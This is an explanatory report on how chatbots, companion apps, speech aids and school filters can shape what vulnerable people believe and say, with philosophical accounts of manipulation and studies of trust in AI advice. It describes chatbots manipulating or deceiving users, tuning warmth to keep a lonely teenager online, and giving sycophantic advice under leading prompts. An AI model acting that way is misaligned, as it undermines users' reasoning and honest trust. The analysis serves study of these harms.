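# AI Influence on What Vulnerable People Think and Say

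## AI systems that talk with people and speak for them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that use ordinary language now answer people's questions, keep them company and draft their messages. They also produce speech for some people with disabilities. One worry is that these systems may change what a person believes or wants. A separate worry is that they may change what a person manages to say to others, even if the person's beliefs and wishes stay the same.

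An AI assistant can mislead a person or misstate their views to others, and either can happen without the other. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to think that the land is degraded scrub, when endangered species live there. Their letter to the planners would then accurately express a mistaken belief. Or the person may know and value the forest but run short of time, and ask the assistant to draft a public comment that misstates their position. Reading the draft before sending it would fix the second problem but not the first.

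Both worries are more serious when a person has few other checks on what an AI system tells them or writes for them. This is often true of children, people in mental distress, people with dementia and people who cannot speak without a device. Influence on them becomes overreach when it goes beyond what they authorised or would endorse on reflection. Three invented people, who reappear in later sections, show how much the circumstances can differ.

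Ines is 15. She changed schools in the autumn, has made no friends there yet, and spends an hour or more most evenings with a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend.

Gordon is 61 and has motor neurone disease, which gradually destroys the nerves that control the muscles. He can no longer speak. He can pick out letters on a screen by looking at them, but this is slow, so his speech device suggests whole sentences and reads aloud the one he chooses.

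Callum is 12. His school gives every pupil an account, and a filter checks each message he writes on it. The filter blocks some messages and reports others to staff.

With Ines, the main question is how the conversations affect her view of herself and other people. With Gordon, it is whether the sentences are his own, even if the opinions are. Callum never talks with the filter, but he may stop writing certain words if he learns that they bring a teacher to his desk.

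### How a language model produces text

Most of these systems use a language model, a program that calculates what is likely to come next in a stretch of text. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word. After "I had a terrible day at", it might assign 40% to "school", 35% to "work" and a tiny fraction of a percent to "lemon". The program picks one token, usually at random, weighted by those probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A reply of two hundred words takes a few hundred rounds. Because of the random draw, the same question can get different replies. Even the developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science.

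The probabilities come from training. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts text from an enormous collection, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when a prediction is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns grammar, medicine and how people console one another from this text, without anyone entering them by hand, and it also learns much that is false or abusive.

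A language model that has only been pretrained is a poor conversation partner. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The pretrained model correctly supplies George W. Bush but then rambles on about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders, because it is continuing the text as if it were a web page. The model with further training names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

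A large part of that further training is preference training, which adjusts a model so that it gives more of the responses that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. Lambert describes the standard recipe in three steps:

1. Developers train the model on examples of instructions and good answers, so that it responds to questions at all.
2. They collect human judgments about which replies are better. A second model, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the scores predict these judgments.
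3. The language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards the kinds of reply that score well.

The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, converts the scores from the second step into the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B. That probability is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead for A means that about 88 people in 100 would choose it.

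Much of the effect of preference training is on tone. Lambert offers two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one advises the person to practice, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one calls the panic a normal reaction, then suggests one quick run-through and a rest. The advice is almost the same, but preference training gives current chatbots the warmer tone, which Ines hears every evening. The reward model's score is only a stand-in for what is good for her, and training that rewards approval can go wrong in ways that need their own section.

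Developers now also train models on text generated from written descriptions of how the model should behave, and they reward correct answers in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Sharma and colleagues note that human feedback is still central.

### Instructions, context and memory

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between a model, such as GPT-5, and a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Two products that run on the same model can therefore behave quite differently.

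The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The company behind Ines's chatbot might instruct the model to be Jude, a 16-year-old who likes the same bands as she does and is always glad to hear from her. A tutoring firm could instruct the same model, with the same weights, to set algebra problems and avoid personal talk. The model's behavior would differ because every prediction depends on the text that comes before it, including the system prompt.

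The context window is the amount of text the model can process at one time. It has to hold the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. An ordinary chat does not change the model's weights, and the model retains nothing between replies, so the software supplies the earlier conversation again at each turn. If Ines writes on Monday that everyone at school hates her, that sentence stays in the input as that chat continues and makes some replies more likely than others. When a chat outgrows the window, the software has to drop or summarise the oldest parts.

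With cross-chat memory, the software stores notes about the user or searches old conversations, then adds the relevant information to the context of a new chat. The model can then produce a question about the chemistry test that Ines mentioned last week. JCOTS describes systems that log large amounts of conversation, and sometimes activity in other apps, to build a detailed long-term record and adapt tone and content to the individual. This is useful to someone who does not want to explain an illness again every day, but replies can also draw on things the user has forgotten disclosing.

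Companies may use conversations to train later models. In a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 71% knew chatbots might use what they type for training. Only 35% correctly rejected the statement that AI can tell true from false.

### The kinds of product

The most familiar chatbots are general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which their makers offer for all kinds of questions and tasks. Replika and Character.AI run on similar technology, but their makers market them for friendship, romance or emotional support. JCOTS concluded that this difference in marketing is a poor basis for policy, since people seek company from both kinds. It cites research by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that only 5% of people who turned to AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship.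 A companion chatbot is therefore better defined as any chatbot that someone designs or uses as a friend, partner or confidant.

Writing assistants work on text meant for somebody else. Some, such as Grammarly and QuillBot, correct or rephrase what the user has written. Others suggest the next few words or a complete reply to an email. The user can refuse any suggestion, but sees it before they have finished deciding what to write.

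Communication aids produce speech or text for people who cannot rely on natural speech. Specialists call the field augmentative and alternative communication, or AAC. The simplest aid is a board of pictures to point at. Electronic aids let a person select letters, words or symbols by touch, switch or eye movement, then speak the result in a synthetic voice. Word prediction has long saved users some effort. A language model can go further and offer entire sentences, as Gordon's device does, based on a few letters, the user's past messages or what the other person has just said.

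Speech brain implants serve people who have lost even more movement. Electrodes in or on the brain record activity while the person tries to speak, and a decoder converts the signals into likely sounds or words. Because the signals are noisy, a language model often helps choose among the candidates by favouring probable word sequences. The words then appear on a screen or play in a synthetic voice. Very few people have these implants, which are still used mostly in research.

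Older filters look for words on a list, while newer ones use a classifier, a model that scores a message for, say, bullying or self-harm. The school or company decides what score will block the message or alert a member of staff, and setting that score lower catches more real trouble but also flags more harmless jokes.

Personal agents can act for a user as well as write for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as systems that pursue a goal using tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, with much less human supervision than a chatbot needs. An agent with access to someone's email can read a message from their sister, write an answer and send it. Users see a chatbot's draft at least once, when they copy it, but they see an agent's message before it is sent only if they or the agent's maker have set it to ask first.

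### How many people use them

About half of American adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. The share using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 42% used chatbots to search for information, the most common purpose, while 10% sought emotional support or advice and 4% companionship. One in five adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), whereas about three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never used a chatbot for anything.

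Chatbot use is higher among teenagers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 from the autumn of 2025, found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. Only about half of the parents thought their teenager used them. Use also starts well below 13, the official minimum age for the most popular chatbots. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026) reported that 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used one. Just 11% of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot".

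It is harder to establish how many young people use AI for comfort, but three further surveys asked about it. The Jed Foundation (2026), an American suicide-prevention charity, questioned more than 5,500 pupils in schools that take part in its programmes, so the sample is not national. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Lure U.S. Teens With Fun, Romance and Hidden Dangers* (2026) covers a nationwide survey of nearly 3,500 teenagers. Researchers at the University of Ottawa analysed answers from 39,761 Ontario pupils.

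| Survey | Who answered | What they had used AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | US, aged 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% of all teenagers |
| uOttawa | Ontario, grades 4–12 | Emotional needs | 20% of all pupils |
| Common Sense Media | US, aged 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users |
| HealthDay | US, aged 13–17 | Emotional or mental health support | 49% of chatbot users |
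| The Jed Foundation | US partner schools | Any use when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% of pupils |

These figures differ less than they appear to. Two of them leave out young people who do not use the technology. As shares of everyone surveyed, the 37% becomes about 32% and the 49% about 29%. The highest figure comes from the loosest question, since a pupil who is stressed about an essay and asks for help with it would count. In everyday use, schoolwork help and emotional support do overlap. In KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas who mostly uses chatbots to study, said that before a chemistry test he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?" Probably between one in eight and one in three young people have taken their feelings to an AI system.

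In the Common Sense Media survey, 56% of children said they would talk first to a trusted adult about feelings or personal problems, 32% said a friend and 5% said a chatbot. Among those who often feel lonely, as Ines does, 14% said a chatbot.

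## Where help ends and overreach begins

People ask for advice because they want it to change what they think or do. A chatbot that never influenced Ines would be useless to her, even for algebra. Whether an influence counts as overreach depends on how it works and on what she agreed to. Philosophers and lawyers have tried to define where overreach begins.

### Five forms of influence

Suppose Ines tells Jude, her companion chatbot, that she may join the school drama club, which meets on Thursday evenings. Jude, or the company behind it, could affect her decision in at least five ways. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes all five, and the table applies its distinctions to her case.

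| Form of influence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers facts, reasons and evidence that the person can examine | A reply points out that two girls she likes are members, and that she can leave after one session |
| Manipulation | Bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason | As she is deciding, a reply brings up the day her class laughed at her |
| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | A reply states that the club is full, when it has places |
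| Coercion | Forcibly restricts the person's options | The company threatens to delete Jude unless she logs in every evening |
| Nudging | Changes how the options are laid out but leaves them open | On Thursdays the app opens on a reminder about the club, and chatting takes one extra tap |

Deception is a special case of manipulation, since someone who reasons well from a false belief can still go wrong. But manipulation can also use the truth. Ines's class did laugh at her, but that has little to do with the drama club, and the reply works by frightening her as she decides. Coercion, by contrast, leaves her reasoning intact. She would understand the threat, and giving in might even be sensible.

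Nudges are harder to classify as help or overreach. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). The two descriptions mean the same thing, and a surgeon has to put one of them first. Philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms turn a nudge into manipulation.

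### What makes influence manipulative

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This view is attractive because someone who notices an influence can weigh or resist it. It also fits chatbots well, since Ines cannot see the system prompt that makes Jude always glad to hear from her, or the stored notes that led to a well-timed question.

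Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, disagrees with the hidden-influence view and gives the example of Zaire, an expert in online marketing who is about to turn 30. She sees more and more advertisements for baby products and knows exactly why. She had not planned to have children, yet she begins to doubt that choice. The advertisers seem to be manipulating her openly. Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, influence stops being manipulation as soon as the victim spots it. That makes the victim partly responsible for preventing manipulation, and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators. This would be particularly bad for a child or someone with dementia.

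Robert Noggle's account concerns what happens in the target's mind. In 1996 he proposed that manipulators try to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of standards, such as that beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. The reply about the day Ines's class laughed at her fits this description, because it gives one bad memory far too much weight. Nagging fits less easily, because a parent who finally buys the phone may have no false belief. Noggle's 2025 version therefore covers any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's better judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers may not accept this explanation of pressure.

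Klenk looks at the manipulator instead. On his account, manipulators aim to make someone do, think or feel something by a chosen method, and do not care whether that method reveals any reasons the person has for it. He first called this "careless" influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan carefully. The idea suits software that tries out thousands of messages and keeps the ones that lengthen conversations, since reasons play no part in the selection. But it is also very broad. Klenk accepts that parents who steer small children without explaining themselves are manipulating them, and suspects that this is often permissible.

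For judging AI systems, it is enough to define manipulation as influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. This includes hidden tricks and open pressure that wears someone down, but not every appeal to emotion. Few people would call a graphic warning about texting while driving manipulative, and a warm reply to someone who is panicking may help them think.

### Harm in the method and harm in the result

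Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm comes from the method itself, which subverts a person's reasoning whatever happens next. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or behaviour is bad for the person. If the reply about her classmates keeps Ines at home and she misses a chance to make friends, she suffers both. If she would have been miserable at the club, she suffers only process harm. The distinction also matters to developers, who can search a model's replies for manipulative techniques before release but cannot yet see how those replies will affect people's lives.

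Sharma and colleagues define situational disempowerment by its results. A person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic or their actions are misaligned with their values. The example of the forest and the development project has already illustrated inaccurate beliefs and misaligned actions. An inauthentic value judgment is subtler. The person knows what lives in the forest and cares about it, but over the course of a conversation is pressured, without noticing, to accept that economic needs should come first.

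Sharma and colleagues define values as lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences. Their definition of disempowerment leaves out several things that critics of AI often complain about. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has lost a skill, but still sees the world accurately and acts on their own values. Deferring to someone else is not disempowering in itself either, and children rightly defer to their parents on many matters. In the researchers' study of 1.5 million conversations, some users who had sent messages an AI assistant had drafted later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

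Disempowerment and overreach overlap, but either can occur without the other. If a chatbot gives Gordon the wrong date for a clinic appointment, he ends up with a false belief, but the chatbot hasn't overreached, because he asked for the date and knows that such systems make mistakes. If a chatbot frightens someone out of a false belief, their view of the world becomes more accurate, but the chatbot has overreached, because they never agreed to that method.

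### Freedom of thought in human rights law

International law already recognises that people have a claim over their own minds. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. In *Freedom of thought*, Shaheed (2021), then UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, explains that the protection of thought is absolute. States may never interfere with the *forum internum*, a person's inner realm, even during a public emergency. They may limit expression, but only by law and where necessary to protect, for instance, public safety or the rights of others. The Convention on the Rights of the Child also recognises freedom of thought, so Ines and Callum have this right as well as Gordon.

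Neither treaty defines "thought". Shaheed proposes that the right has four parts:

- People need not disclose their thoughts.
- Nobody may punish them for their thoughts.
- Nobody may impermissibly alter their thoughts.
- They should have an environment that enables free thought, which some contributors to the report take to include being taught to think critically.

The ban on alteration matters most for chatbots, and its scope depends almost entirely on the word "impermissibly", because lessons, sermons and advertisements all alter thoughts. People reported practices to Shaheed that included torture, re-education programmes and involuntary treatment for supposed mental illness, which are very different from a friendly app. Shaheed also examines how existing and emerging technologies may violate the right, but presents the report as a first attempt to map it and leaves the debate about its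 limits open.

The line between thought and expression is also unclear. People often find out what they think by saying it, as Ines does when she types out her day to Jude. Some scholars argue that a notebook or a phone can be part of a person's thinking. Shaheed cites studies in which people, including some with dementia, used smartphones or social media as a substitute for memory. He observes that giving such records absolute protection would cause difficulties for the justice system, and the right to privacy already gives them qualified protection.

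Courts have settled little of this. More than 100 national constitutions recognise freedom of thought, but the UN's Human Rights Committee has, with one possible exception, decided such complaints under other rights. The treaty the Committee oversees also binds states, whereas companies run most chatbots. In an opinion article, *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, Radsch (2026) argues that no clear restrictions stop corporations from interfering with mental autonomy. That is too sweeping, since the European Union bans some manipulative uses of AI that are likely to cause significant harm. But she is right that the human right to freedom of thought, on its own, gives Ines little protection against a product.

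### The argument that overreach is wrong

The case against overreach has four premises:

1. People have a claim to form and express their own thoughts.
2. Some AI influence bypasses or weakens their reasoning, or replaces their expression.
3. They did not authorise this influence and would not endorse it on reflection.
4. Influence of this kind violates their claim, whatever its result.

It follows that such influence wrongs people even when the result is good. Each premise has its critics.

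The claim in premise 1 is to a fair chance of making up one's own mind, which is compatible with a great deal of influence. An obvious objection is that all conversation influences people, and a chatbot has to adopt some tone and mention some facts before others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudging with a story about a crowded underground train. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival out of the door and make him late for a job interview. Similarly, some warmth in a chatbot's replies may be unavoidable, but it does not follow that a company may tune that warmth to keep a lonely 15-year-old online. The story does not settle which influences are like the shove, so the argument still needs its other premises.

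The philosopher Sarah Buss objects more radically that manipulated people usually still make their own choices, and that much manipulation is benign or even valuable, as in courtship. But false beliefs make people less able to reach their chosen goals, even when they make their own choices. Manipulation in courtship may be acceptable because both people would agree to it.

Premise 2 raises the problem of intent. A language model may not have purposes in the way a con artist does, and if manipulation requires intent, software without it cannot manipulate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several responses. Philosophers could drop the requirement, say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or trace the manipulation back to designers who took too little care to prevent it. *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) drops intent and defines AI manipulation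 as subtle, covert influence on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness. Read literally, this definition may be too broad, since few people are fully aware of why even an honest answer convinced them.

In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a Cardiff University blog post, Klenk argues that influence can be non-accidental without being intentional, because what a system optimises for explains its effects. If software keeps the messages that bring users back, and guilt brings users back, then the guilt is no accident, even if no employee chose it. This is enough to call the influence manipulative. Saying that it *wrongs* Ines requires more, because only people and organisations can owe her anything. The fault lies with a company that chose the optimisation target or failed to check how the software was reaching it. If a careful company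 could not have foreseen the effect, Ines has still been harmed, but it is doubtful that anyone has wronged her.

One objection to Premise 3 is that many users ask for advice and defer willingly, and deciding whom to trust is itself a way of running one's own life. A busy person who tells an assistant to answer routine emails as it sees fit has authorised the replies. But authorisation has limits. Gordon has agreed to let his device finish his sentences, not to let it soften his complaints. Authorisation also counts for less when people have little idea what they are agreeing to, or when the system itself led them to defer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of manipulative tactics includes making someone doubt their own judgment so that they will rely on the manipulator's advice. A user who defers for that reason has not freely authorised anything.

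The second half of premise 3, about endorsement on reflection, seems to assume a "true self" that does the endorsing. This is the weakest point in the argument. Values change, often through conversation, and Ines is still working out what hers are. A person with dementia may now enjoy things they would once have refused. And if a chatbot has changed someone's values, the changed person may well approve. Sharma and colleagues treat values as something each person has to discover for themselves, which rules out letting developers decide what users really want but gives no method for telling whether someone has discovered a value or drifted into it. The problem is smaller for particular messages, since Gordon can report that a sentence was not what he meant without a theory of the self. It is greatest for slow changes in outlook, because nobody can compare Ines with the girl she would have become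 without Jude.

Even if the other premises hold, the fourth may seem too strict. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and her friend Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Irving probably did the right thing, but it would still have been better to help her honestly. This suggests that the manipulation was wrong to some extent, but that something more important outweighed it. Philosophers call a wrong that can be outweighed in this way a *pro tanto* wrong.

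Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, since people use mild forms of it all the time to smooth over awkwardness. Sophie Gibert holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Her view weakens the argument less than it seems to, because premise 1 already asserts a right of that kind. The argument can support only a presumption that overreach needs a justification, which a good result may sometimes provide.

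### Three tests on hard cases

One can ask three questions about a doubtful case. Would the influence still work if the person knew how and why it was operating? Would they endorse it later? Could they have refused it?

A man who believes that the government caused a flood in his town argues about it with a chatbot. The chatbot asks what convinced him, shows him that a key photograph comes from another country, and acknowledges what officials got wrong. Even if he knew exactly what the developers had designed the chatbot to do, the evidence about the photograph could still convince him. He can also end the conversation. If he changes his mind, he can give the reasons as his own. This is rational persuasion, and it passes all three tests.

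Now suppose the chatbot claims to have lost a brother in the flood, and he gives up his theory out of pity. He still ends up with a more accurate belief about the flood, but the influence depends on a lie, and he would have good reason to resent it if he found out. If he had only asked for help with a tax form, even an honest campaign to change his mind would go beyond his request, although he could tell the chatbot to stop.

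The disclosure test is good at catching tricks but often misses pressure, which can work even on people who understand it. Zaire knows all about the baby advertisements, and they still work on her. Ines might read a full account of how companion apps bring users back and still open hers at nine o'clock. Failing the test is therefore a strong sign of overreach, but passing it is only weak evidence that there is none.

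The endorsement test, by contrast, can approve too much. If a chatbot had talked a man *into* a conspiracy theory, he would probably be grateful too. The test works better if the person judges the method as well as the belief, and does so after some time away from the system. Even then, someone with dementia may not remember the conversation.

Whether a person could have refused depends on how hard it would have been to refuse. When Gordon's device suggests "I'm fine, thank you", he can reject it and spell out a complaint about his carer letter by letter, but everyone at the dinner table has to wait while he does, so he is much less free to refuse than he appears. Callum cannot refuse his school's filter at all. The filter may still be justified, since adults may decide some things for a 12-year-old, but the school has to justify it on grounds other than his consent.

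Suicide is the hardest case. A woman tells a chatbot that she intends to kill herself. The chatbot takes her seriously, asks who could come and be with her, and gives her the number of a crisis line. None of this requires hiding anything from her, and she remains free to end the conversation. If the service alerts the emergency services against her wishes, it fails the refusal test outright. She may be thankful later, but at the time that is only a prediction. Overriding her refusal can be justified only by the risk to her life and the possibility that the crisis has narrowed her thinking.

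A lie is harder to defend. The chatbot might tell the woman that her sister is on the way when nobody has called the sister. As with Tonya, this could be right on balance if honest means had failed and the lie kept her alive. But designing chatbots to lie in such cases would be a mistake, because people in crisis would learn that they could not rely on what a chatbot tells them. A better option is to ask users, while they are well, whom the service should contact in an emergency. The service would then be following the woman's own instructions when it alerted that person, even if she objected that night.

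## Who is vulnerable, and to what

The woman in crisis, Ines and Gordon are all vulnerable, meaning an AI system is more likely to influence them against their interests, but the reasons and remedies differ. The woman in crisis would reason as well as anyone in an ordinary week. Ines is lonely this autumn but may not be next year. Gordon's paralysis is permanent, but his judgment is as good as ever.

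### Groups, situations and dependence

Research ethics has traditionally identified vulnerable people by group. The Belmont Report, an American statement of principles from 1979, named racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and people in institutions. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) reviews the objections to such lists. One is that they reduced the issue to whether someone could give informed consent, and consent doesn't make a dangerous experiment safer. Another is that the lists grew until nearly everyone belonged to some vulnerable group.

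*GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a recent safety test for chatbots, has similar problems. It counts a request as unsafe if the user is identifiably an older adult and the request matches one of 50 listed risks without precautions. One example is asking how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. Ten leading models responded safely to between 23% and 90% of such requests. Some of the dangers are real, but a 66-year-old retired electrician may not need a warning about ladders. Another of the test's examples, a user who feels old, finds life meaningless and asks for the highest tower nearby, would be alarming at any age.

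The legal theorist Martha Fineman treats vulnerability as part of the human condition, since everyone's body can fail and everyone depends on others. Rogers and colleagues agree, but argue that this cannot explain why some people have a stronger claim to help, so they distinguish *inherent* vulnerability, which comes from our bodies and needs and varies with age and health, from *situational* vulnerability, which comes from circumstances. A flood can make any family vulnerable, but an insured family in a rich country may recover in a few weeks, while a poor family may never recover.

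In *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability* (2019), the philosopher Florencia Luna describes vulnerability as a set of layers rather than a fixed label. Ines's layers include her age, her new school, her evenings alone and a product that always responds warmly to her. One good friend would remove a layer, though others, such as her age, would remain. Some layers also trigger others, as when loneliness leads to late nights with Jude, which leave her too tired to talk to anyone at school. In *Vulnerability in practice*, Victor, Luna and colleagues give priority to preventing such cascades.

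Goodin instead asks *to whom* a person is vulnerable. He argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people are vulnerable to particular agents whose choices can harm their interests, and that those agents have a special duty to protect them. Exploitation is easiest when the stronger party controls something the weaker party needs and cannot get elsewhere. On this view, the maker of Gordon's speech device owes him more than a phone company owes someone who uses word prediction to text a little faster.

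Goodin holds that it makes no difference how the dependence arose. The philosopher Eva Kittay disagrees, and the example of chatbots supports her objection. If a company designed Jude so that Ines would miss him, it bears more responsibility than a company whose product she happened to rely on during a bad month.

### Advice from an assistant that is always wrong

These accounts give little information about whether people can find out they have received bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They then discussed five of the questions with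 a language model, for up to five minutes each.

The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, which gave it a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants then switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Participants | Learned the correct answer after each conversation? | Model always right before | Model right half the time | Model always wrong before |
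|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one that the participant had been unsure about. In the third, the researchers picked a question that each participant had answered correctly, with about 95% confidence on average, so the model always argued for a wrong answer. Without feedback, 48% of people abandoned their correct answer for a model that had been wrong four times running, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. The model's record of errors did not detectably put people off, but the gap could easily be chance, so it does not mean that people prefer bad advisers. With feedback, only 21% followed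 the model that had always been wrong.

The third experiment also gave some students a one-line hint from the assistant instead of a conversation. Hints persuaded 17% of the students who received them, while conversations persuaded 42%. In the fourth experiment, other participants played the adviser in some pairs. Across all conversations, participants ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. People trusted the model from the first conversation and lost trust only when they learned of its mistakes.

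People sometimes follow an assistant's advice even after noticing that it is unreliable. In the first experiment, people who had talked with the always-wrong model rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% took its final piece of advice. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of cybersecurity advice, participants completed 16 of 30 tasks using a chatbot's incorrect advice, and some of those who followed it had rated their trust in the chatbot as very low.

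Jones and colleagues also examined which people were easiest to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants completed a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. The model's success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for people who scored one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth. Most of this effect came from "need for cognition", a disposition to think hard about things, which reduced the model's success by about the same amount. Self-rated expertise did not protect people. Those who knew more physics answered more of the physics questions correctly, but they were no better at resisting a wrong argument.

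These personal differences matter much less than feedback. In the third experiment, feedback cut the always-wrong model's success by 27 points, about seven times the effect of one standard deviation in susceptibility. Lacking an independent check therefore makes people vulnerable, whatever their age or intelligence. People often ask chatbots about matters on which they will never get a correct answer to compare. If Jude's replies suggest that the girls at school look down on Ines, nobody will tell her if they are wrong, and she has no friend there to laugh at the idea.

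The check must also be independent of the system. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (Kolb, 2026) tested four language models on five versions of a dementia-care prompt, ranging from a neutral question to one that invoked authority and asked for help carrying out a plan. All four models gave worse advice as the prompts became more leading. Mistral Large's score, assigned by another language model, fell the most, from 6.0 out of 7 to 0.2. A carer who asks a chatbot leading questions may be a poor check on what the same chatbot tells the patient.

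Jones and colleagues' results have limits. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, all five conversations took place in one session, and the researchers measured beliefs immediately afterwards. The questions were about facts, and people may hold political or moral views more firmly. The experiments included no children, and the researchers did not set out to recruit people with dementia or intellectual disabilities. The results show how ordinary adults behave without a check, and people who find it harder to weigh an argument are probably influenced at least as much.

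### Which account predicts harm best

The best evidence from real use comes from Sharma and colleagues, who also searched their 1.5 million conversations for four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: distress or isolation, reliance on the AI system, emotional attachment to it, and treating it as an authority. About one in 300 conversations contained signs of severe distress or isolation. The share of conversations that risked disempowering the user mostly rose with the severity of each condition. Signs of actual harm, such as regret or acting on a false belief, were most strongly associated with attachment and with treating the system as an authority.

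Both of those conditions concern the person's relationship with the system, so dependence, broadly defined, is the best predictor so far. But the evidence is correlational, and one language model rated both the conditions and the harm from the same transcripts. A user who writes "you know better than me" will tend to score highly on both. The study also did not record users' age or disability, so it could not compare groups on either. Nobody has yet tested all three accounts on the same people.

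Each account also misses cases that another would catch. Group labels miss the bereaved 40-year-old. They also suggest that young adults are safe. Fan and colleagues do list emotional influence as something younger adults resist, but most of Jones and colleagues' easily persuaded students were in their early twenties. A person's situation can change within days, and a company can detect this only by studying what people disclose. Dependence takes time to develop, but people in the experiments trusted the model from the start. Dependence can also be harmless. Gordon relies on his device for almost every word and still knows exactly what he thinks.

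Group labels have a practical advantage because a company can apply an age limit without judging anyone's state of mind. This helps explain why laws, including the European Union's AI Act, still name groups. But to decide what help someone needs, it is more useful to ask how much they rely on the system and who else could tell them it was wrong.

### Children

Experiments with young children have mostly used robots. In a typical "selective trust" task, two informants give a child conflicting answers and the child decides which to believe. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites an experiment by Stower, Kappas and Sommer in which children trusted a robot over a human. *A race to belief* (2025) lists another in which younger children, but not older ones, trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot. So young children do not automatically believe machines, and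 the speaker's accuracy seems to matter.

The way adults describe a machine can also affect how children judge it. In *The Minds That Matter*, children rated robots as better sources of information and better social partners when the experimenter described them as having any kind of mind. This is a reason for concern about chatbots that present themselves as friends with feelings, though a short task with a robot is very different from months of conversation.

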